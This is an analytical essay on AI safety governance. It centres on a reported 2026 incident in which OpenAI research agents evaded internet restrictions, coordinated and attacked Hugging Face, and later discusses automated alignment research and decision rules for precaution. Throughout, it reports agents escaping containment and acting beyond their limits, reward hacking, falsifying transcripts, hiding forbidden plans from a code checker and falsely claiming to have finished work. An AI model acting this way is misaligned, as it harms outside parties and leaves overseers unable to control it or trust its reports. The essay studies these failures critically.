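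In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer step by step. Many were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways to do both, and that an internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the messages between agents were. The security team repaired the damage, and OpenAI resumed a set of difficult cybersecurity tests.

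The agents got out again within days. Starting on 11 July, a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Many had been given impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have been looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Some wrote in their reasoning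 that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The timing condition from earlier cases fits this incident well. OpenAI's timeline dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. The attack began 46 days later, and OpenAI connected the agents to it after 55 days, so

τ/*T* = 55 ÷ 46 ≈ 1.2.

The response was about nine days too slow, although it needed no treaty or new invention. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

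OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the test was easier than real monitoring because the company already knew what to look for. Written records may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

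### Learning from failures, and undoing them

AI developers can learn from a failure in ways that nuclear engineers can't. Engineers couldn't repeat the Chernobyl accident to find out what would have prevented it, but a developer can put the same model back in a similar situation thousands of times and change one thing at a time. After the AI incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such attempts more than 100 times rarer.

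Amodei also thinks feedback has become much more useful. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers could use a delay in 2026 to learn things about alignment that they could not have learned from the same delay in 2023.

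Training can make the problem worse in the meantime, though. It rewards a model for completing tasks, so if the model cheats and nobody notices, the reward makes cheating more likely. AI researchers call this reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, training reinforced complex cheating, which became more common. OpenAI learned this from the records only afterwards.

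Outsiders learn even less. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied a single week in July, and the earlier events in training were outside their remit. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text notes. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Air-crash investigators in most countries have legal powers of this kind and don't need an airline's invitation.

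The harm from the July incident was largely reversible. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model that had driven the attack, and Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. As long as a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, which makes correction much easier than with asbestos in a lung or CFCs in the stratosphere.

That advantage disappears if someone else has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A thief can copy them, and a company that publishes them can't take them back. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its agents soon. A botnet of the kind Amodei fears could also keep running on other people's machines after the developer shut down its own machines.

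### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI first responded by pausing some training of its most advanced models and moving resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

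On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and used an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

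OpenAI had clearly become faster at correcting problems. It took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer, but less than a week to respond in September. It had also told staff to stop the relevant activity after any alert of the highest severity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of timely correction, because OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model.

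But the training pauses came after agents had reached outside systems, and the companies decide when the pauses end. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were still citing the September pause as evidence of their caution, but Webtekno could not establish in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* whether it was still in force.

Anthropic's latest delay came closer to acting early. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the extra time helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had told investors in October, before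 its shares went on sale, about a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false disclosure to investors carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a leading model, Anthropic would not use it to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer absurdly small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to people driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who need to stop the car and not just slow down a little. As a starting point he supposes that six more generations of models separate the beginning of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting periods would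 then add at most

6 × 14 = 84 days

under Anthropic's promise, but 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these numbers a law might buy about a year, and the voluntary version would buy less than three months.

### Who would pay, and who could insist

Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI, say the September pause was a real competitive setback. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they use it to show how hard it is to be cautious without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards. Anthropic likewise warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that pauses bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to others, including its rivals. Pollution is a similar problem, and companies didn't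 clean it up until governments required all of them to.

Some incentives work in the other direction. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic recruits people partly through its safety practices, and that other companies copy a practice once they start losing candidates over it. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day it announced the delay. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

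Governments could remove the disadvantage by imposing the same duties on everyone, but so far the American government has asked companies to volunteer. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also has no common auditor chosen by the government and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

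In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that the heads of several leading AI companies backed Amodei's call to slow down, but Trump rejected it and a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to hold back China. The US and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Chernobyl, governments also settled for duties to warn one another, but the IAEA already existed and could draft the treaties, whereas no international body has comparable authority and expertise in AI.

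Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic began working with METR in October. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the promise in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but reports that the companies have not given full access of this kind, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result.

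### Which remedies exist

Much of what would have stopped the July attack already existed. OpenAI had safeguards for its customers and monitors for chains of thought, but it had not applied them to these tests, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. Similarly, Canada already had a remedy for the cod fishery and needed to use it. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models this capable with access to software tools.

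But researchers told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The underlying problem is that the agents did things no one wanted. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". The company is training models to distrust such instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible, but it warns that future incidents may look different. No method is known to work on systems much more capable than today's, though some developers hope that AI systems will help find one.

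Legislators have more to work with. Kingdon's model suggests that a proposal has to be ready before a crisis, and Amodei's second essay outlines a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI's use in improving itself, and a slower pace of development. Altman and Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before a model passes each new threshold of capability. They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from chains of thought. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would enforce the thresholds.

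### Slow adoption or no second try

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect most of these problems to be manageable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electricity, since they had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will also transform the economy over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and companies have to prove that a system is reliable. People would therefore see accidents while AI still had limited power, and would have time to respond. They prefer many overlapping defences to trying to stop the technology.

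The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The damage was small, and ordinary measures such as monitoring and better isolation would have helped a great deal. But the model behind the attack had no customers and did harm from inside the company developing it, so the slow adoption of AI by banks and hospitals did not protect Hugging Face. Adoption has also been fast within the AI industry. According to Amodei, models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that running powerful agents without the usual safeguards was a familiar kind of control failure, and that OpenAI is correcting it.

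Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this kind of learning will stop working. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them in detail, so they can't choose exactly what goals a system ends up with.
2. A system with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as people are able to stop it.
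3. All the tests that people survive take place while they are still able to stop it.
4. The first serious failure after that point leaves nobody able to make a correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superhuman AI to a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't reach for repairs after launch. They predict that more capable systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that fixes which work on weaker systems will fail on the decisive one. They want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium describes similar demands about earlier technologies. In 1932, for example, Clement Attlee supported putting civil aviation under international control because he feared that bombers would wipe out civilisation. That history doesn't refute any step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

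The July incident gives good support to the first step, because OpenAI had not intended its agents to band together or attack another company. It gives some support to the second, because agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from a scorer. But these agents seem to have been pursuing a good test score, which is very different from planning to overpower humanity. They also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part.

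People recovered from the July incident, but that is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect recoverable failures to come first. That expectation also means nobody can safely test their central claim, because the only conclusive test would be the disaster itself. People can test whether a fix for one generation of models works on the next. The September escape, a few weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls, is a bad sign, but it isn't a clean test because OpenAI was still upgrading some of its systems in late August.

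A planner doesn't have to decide which side is right to see the danger of a plan that relies on correcting failures afterwards. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a decisive failure of this kind, such a plan has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, however well it handles everything else.

Amodei takes a position between the two. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of one of his earlier essays, mocks his strategy as relying on "a history of pulling through seemingly at the last minute". That is hardly fair, since he now wants laws that would slow his own company down. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to learn this in time.

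## Could AI systems solve the safety problem themselves before it is too late?

Some developers hope that AI will help them align systems far more capable than today's. This would be an unusual technical rescue, because the progress that supplies the remedy also brings the danger closer. By contrast, BASF's chemists did not hasten the wheat shortage that Crookes had predicted by looking for a better catalyst.

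Researchers call this approach automated alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out a typical version of the plan before criticising it. All four work at the UK AI Security Institute. The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build AI agents that can do empirical safety research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests.
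2. They check that the agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
3. People and agents work out how to align the next, slightly more capable generation, and estimate the chance that it is scheming.
4. If that chance is low enough, the developers deploy the new generation, which helps to align and assess the one after it.
5. People hand over more of the work each time, and take a back seat once the agents outdo them at every relevant task.

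The hope is that each generation is only a little more capable than the last, so the agents never face a problem far beyond them. But every assessment has to be right. If each had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten were all right would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. A scheming system that passed its assessment would then help to assess its own successor.

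### Why some researchers would try it anyway

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automating this research mainly because AI capabilities may advance very quickly once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. He thinks human safety researchers are too few and too slow to keep up, so he wants developers to aim for an AI that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

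He thinks this is an easier goal than an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the artificial researcher, which would help them finish sooner. They might also be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence directly. He considers several alternatives but thinks it unwise to rely on any of them. Alignment could turn out to be easy, advanced AI could take a long time to arrive, governments could keep up a long pause, or AI could help scientists copy human brains into computers.

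Carlsmith sets three conditions for automated safety research to succeed. People must be able to tell good alignment research from bad. They must prevent scheming, or else get honest work out of systems that scheme, an option he finds frightening. And they must commit enough computing power, staff, data and time. Even with automated researchers, he considers extra time extremely valuable, because doing safety research frantically while capabilities advance rapidly would be very dangerous.

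How well people can judge research depends on its kind. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up. In sciences such as biology, experiments eventually expose most bad ideas. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and much long-range forecasting, people can only think and argue, and they often never agree. He is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that experiments can check, and he wants to use that research to improve how people judge the rest. For example, researchers could keep a recent string theory result out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answer.

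Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing almost everything over to AIs, including strategic decisions and the development of later systems. It recommends this only if developers are in a great rush and can't get more time, and warns that it "poses huge risks". The AIs would have to be free of scheming and show good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. They would also have to stay that way through the equivalent of decades of human work, while dealing with outside dangers such as a rival company's badly aligned system.

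If the first AIs were good enough, even if imperfect, they would make their successors more trustworthy, and those successors would do the same in turn. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this can happen but says it is unclear how the process works or how hard it is to achieve.

It estimates that people would need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safely. If that went well, the AIs would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, perhaps a month. The 90 per cent is a judgement, and it applies only if the first step goes well. If the chance of that were 60 per cent, the chance of success by this route would be about 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. Counting only the month would leave out the months of preparation, which make up most of the response time.

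Carlsmith worries that talk of handing safety work to AIs will make people complacent about the work humans have to do first, much as the promise of carbon removal may have weakened climate policy.

### Ten known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of the plan's first step, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers had already studied:

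- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak)
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code.

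Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for the agents to improve on. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark did not improve. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

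For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also used an auditing tool called Petri to simulate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. These results are good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just find a trick for the original tests.

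The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

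But the people submitted an idea without seeing any score, whereas the agents could try again after every failure. The agents' winner was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, we would still expect the highest to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues also do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents are cheap, though, at about 4 dollars an hour compared with the 150 dollars the researchers received.

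The agents also relied heavily on published research. Ninety-eight per cent of their methods against sycophancy built on an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29 per cent, though the researchers ran each version only once.

Chen and colleagues monitored all 1,601 runs and flagged 39, or 2.4 per cent, in which the agent cheated. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved its code. A few runs fell into more than one group. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

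The true rate could be higher, since 39 counts only the cases that Chen and colleagues caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents and also confirmed the suspected cases, so the checker and the agents may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

They also ran an early test of the plan's central step, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

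That is impressive for so little data. But the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the two systems were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index. Claude Sonnet 5 was also improving the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues then reported, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the audit than the tests on small models are.

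### Why "well-characterized" matters

The paper on the same experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a narrower title. It drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already understand well enough to measure. The paper also softens the blog post's statement that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. In the paper, evaluations chosen in advance determine this, which is more accurate because fallible people still choose them.

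A benchmark exists only after somebody has noticed a failure, described it and written a test for it, so the agents began with much of the work done. If the failure had been new, or so rare that nobody had seen it, they would have had no benchmark to work on. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of contact between hundreds of agents over several days. Audits limited to five turns of conversation would be unlikely to reveal anything similar.

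Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to widen the range. Researchers could train a model on the failures of past generations to predict new failures in the next. They could find better ways to estimate the risk of very rare failures, so that agents have a number to improve on. They could also build a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Chen and colleagues used none of these methods in their experiment. They also did not check whether their fixes survive long further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

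### A sincere mistake

If nobody finds a way to align the next system, the developers at least know they have failed and can decide not to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that everybody will believe the plan has worked when it hasn't. They set sabotage aside by assuming that the agents are not scheming.

The argument depends on the difference between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. A mathematical proof is crisp because experts can reliably agree on whether it is correct. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future system is fuzzy. People handle some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but their judgement is systematically wrong on others. An agent that learns from human approval on these other tasks will learn to repeat the errors people make or miss.

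Two of these hard tasks are central to the plan. Researchers can't safely give a very powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers to honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean. They also have to combine many such results into one estimate of the risk.

An invented example shows how the second task can go wrong. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test, while a scheming one passes a third of the time. If a system passes ten independent tests, the results favour "safe" over "scheming" by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any system pass. A scheming system would then pass them all with probability

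0.05 + 0.95 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the results favour "safe" by only about 20 to 1. If the researchers had started at even odds, the chance that the system is scheming would be nearly 5 per cent, when they thought it was about 1 in 59,000. Running a hundred more tests with the same possible flaw would hardly change this.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI would make the problem worse. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training for human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. AI may also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the system being tested that the test is for scheming. Reviewers would also have far more research to read, and they might not be able to follow some of the arguments in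 it.

AI systems already misreport their work under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Testers can easily catch these errors because they know the task is impossible, but in alignment research there may be nobody who knows that.

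Someone who wrongly declares a superintelligence safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake through further experiments. Past scientific errors have not always carried that risk. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and they could be wrong for decades without harm before experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise.

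### Replies and remedies

Carlsmith's essay, published a year earlier, contains a partial answer. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products also need to know when its work is good, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve much of the problem. He concedes that the solutions may come too late, and that mistakes do less harm in most of those fields. He also expects that building the first trustworthy AI researcher will mostly take a great deal of ordinary experimental work.

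A commenter on the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objected that its picture of research is too narrow because it leaves out lucky discoveries and ideas from outside the field. The objection is fair, but somebody would still need to judge whether an unexpected discovery was correct.

A bigger limitation is that Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail but ran no experiments and don't estimate how often it would fail. Anthropic's results don't rebut their argument either, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with clear scores, citing the risk of undetected errors as a reason.

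Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for tasks that people judge badly. The first is to train them on similar tasks that are easier to judge and hope that the skill carries over, but confirming that it had carried over would require judging the hard task. The second is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people check AI. For instance, two AIs might debate a claim until a person has to judge only one small point. Some of those points would still be matters of judgement, and existing methods don't have a good way to combine uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

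Researchers can test such methods now on problems with known answers. For example, non-experts could use AI to judge work in a field where experts can check their judgments. Or one team could tell an AI to hide errors in research papers while another uses AI to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short blog post, describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI output without warning and count how many notice. Researchers who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to catch subtle ones. The post's author now thinks the test mostly doesn't work as designed, but that something like it may be worth trying.

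### Would safety research speed up as much?

AI would also speed up the work that makes systems more dangerous. Automation therefore shortens both the lead time and the response time, and whether it helps depends on which shrinks more.

Suppose that the work needed to build a dangerous system and the work needed to make it safe would each take people 12 months. Agents then take over most of both jobs and do their part 30 times as fast, a speed that Redwood Research thinks AIs at the level of top experts might exceed. If people still have to do a share *h* at their usual pace, each job takes

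12 × (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ 30) months.

If humans still do 5 per cent of the capability work, it takes about one month. If they still do 20 per cent of the safety work, that takes about 2.7 months. The two would have finished together without automation, but with it the safety work finishes more than seven weeks after the capability work, even though it goes over four times as fast as before. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

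There are good reasons to expect the human share to be larger in safety research. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, points to tasks that are "unsafe to verify". A developer can test a new way to make a model better at coding and try again if it fails, but finding out whether a powerful system would betray its users if it had the chance is much riskier. Chen and colleagues add that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them would take much longer.

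Other considerations favour safety. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Redwood Research thinks safety work gains more than capability work from extra thinking, which will become plentiful once AI can do it. It describes the balance as a tax, meaning the effort needed to keep systems trustworthy as a fraction of the effort put into making them more capable. A tax of 100 per cent means equal effort on both. Redwood Research expects the tax to become small eventually, but says it could be anywhere from negligible to 1,000 per cent before then, a range too wide to be of much use to a planner.

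### If alignment succeeded

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann argues that complete success at alignment would still leave serious dangers. Even if each AI system does what its specification requires, he argues, it still has to act in a world of other systems, people and institutions, and their combined effects can be harmful.

One of Großmann's examples is predictive policing. If a program sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the program uses those observations to send still more police. He also imagines a small group of hackers facing unfamiliar software. An AI that never helps with an attack might still explain how the software is built and interpret its error messages, which could be all the hackers were missing. He also cites experiments in which teams of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single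 agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

Großmann admits that none of the group experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the experiments can't show what perfectly aligned agents would do together. His separate claim that alignment is unsolvable relies partly on worst-case mathematical results, which don't rule out success with restricted systems. But he is right that aligning each system doesn't guarantee a safe world. Redwood Research's plan partly allows for this, since its AIs would have to handle outside dangers as well as align their successors. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution "that may never come" could delay other measures people already need.

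### What researchers have demonstrated

| Step of the plan | Evidence so far | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do safety research | They reduced ten known failures, mostly in small models | They can also fix failures that have no benchmark |
| People check the agents for scheming | Monitors caught cheating by agents that hid it little | Monitors would catch an agent that hides its goals well |
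| Agents align a stronger system | One early trial came within 7 percentage points of the released model | This works when the stronger system is far more capable |
| People and agents estimate the remaining risk | Neither version of Anthropic's experiment tried this | They can find the errors that their evidence shares |
| The new system repeats the process | No trial over several generations | Mistakes do not build up |
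| The work finishes in time | Only estimates, such as Redwood Research's month | Capabilities do not advance faster than safety |

The first row is a real achievement that few people would have expected from the AI systems of 2023, but it lends little support to the fourth row, on which the decision to deploy depends. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy gets a score soon after each training run, while an agent estimating the chance that its successor will scheme has no such score to learn from. If that estimate is badly wrong, people may find out only after deploying the system.

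## How should a safety plan treat a rescue that may not come?

Planners have to choose what to do before they know whether a rescue will come. One way to choose is to look at how badly each option could end. In *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis*, the ecological economist Costanza (2000) did this for environmental policy by comparing a society that acts as if technology will solve its problems with one that acts as if it may not. For either society, energy could become cheap and unlimited or resources could stay scarce, which gives four possible futures.

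| | Energy becomes cheap and unlimited | Resources stay scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if technology will save us | "Star Trek": +2.5 | "Mad Max": −8.1 |
| Act as if it may not | "Big Government": +1.0 | "Ecotopia": +5.8 |

In "Star Trek", physicists perfect a new kind of nuclear fusion just as resources are running short. In "Mad Max", oil production peaks and nobody finds a cheap replacement. In "Big Government", officials hold fusion back while they check that it is safe, and in "Ecotopia", people live well while using less. Costanza asked 418 people in the United States and Sweden to rate how much they would like to live in each world, from −10 to +10, and the numbers are their average scores. Most of them were attending talks or lectures, and he calls the survey unscientific. His conclusion would still hold as long as people rated "Mad Max" the worst.

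He used maximin, a rule that selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome was −8.1 for relying on technology and +1.0 for caution, so he chose caution. He added that a cautious society can change course if fusion arrives, whereas the people in Mad Max can't build Ecotopia because they no longer have the infrastructure. He compared relying on an energy source that nobody has invented to jumping off a skyscraper and hoping to invent a parachute on the way down.

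Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so under maximin that person must take the dull job, however safe flying is. Maximin's answer also depends on which disasters the planner remembered to include. If a cautious society could collapse too, for instance because it lacked the technology to stop a plague, the case for caution would be much less clear.

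Costanza accepts that a planner who knew something about the probabilities should use them, and his own scores show how likely the rescue would have to be. If energy becomes unlimited, caution costs 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 points. If it doesn't, relying on technology costs 5.8 + 8.1 = 13.9 points. Relying on technology is therefore the better bet only if the chance of unlimited energy exceeds

13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 1.5) ≈ 90 per cent.

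### A rule that uses probabilities

Costanza's table leaves out the possibility that the danger isn't real. A fuller rule needs five quantities:

- *q*, the chance that the danger is real
- *p*, the chance that a rescue arrives in time if the danger is real
- *L*, the loss if no rescue arrives
- *C*, the cost of acting early
- *r*, the share of the risk that early action removes

If planners wait, they should expect to lose *q*(1 − *p*)*L*. If they act early, they pay *C* and should expect to lose *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* on top of it. Early action therefore pays if

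*q*(1 − *p*)*rL* > *C*.

Suppose the loss would be 100, early action costs 2, and it removes half the risk. The rule then gives the following thresholds.

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is right only if the chance of rescue exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 4 per cent or less | Waiting is right at any chance of rescue |

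Few historical records could justify waiting in the case in the top row. By Laplace's rule, ten rescues out of ten would give the next one a chance of about 92 per cent, and passing 96 per cent would take more than 23 in a row. But someone who thinks the danger is only 10 per cent likely to be real can reasonably wait with a rescue rate of 70 per cent. So people who agree about history can still disagree about what to do if they differ on whether this danger is real.

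Under this rule, past false alarms are a reason to lower *q* but not to raise *p*. A planner who does both counts the same false alarms twice.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises back to 96 per cent for a danger that is 10 per cent likely to be real. This is a problem for dangers such as human extinction, because an advocate could justify almost any sacrifice by naming a large enough loss. The rule gives sensible answers only if there is some evidence for *q* and *r* as well, and if *C* includes any disasters that early action might cause.

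### Deterrence, learning and irreversible choices

The chance of rescue, treated as fixed so far, may be lower if planners wait, because people who expect a rescue put less work into it. Suppose the danger is 10 per cent likely to be real and the chance of rescue is 70 per cent. Waiting is then better, with an expected loss of 3 against 3.5 for early action. If relying on the rescue cuts its chance to 60 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 4 and early action is better. In the climate model from Imperial College London, even a 10 per cent chance that carbon removal would fail justified much faster emission cuts.

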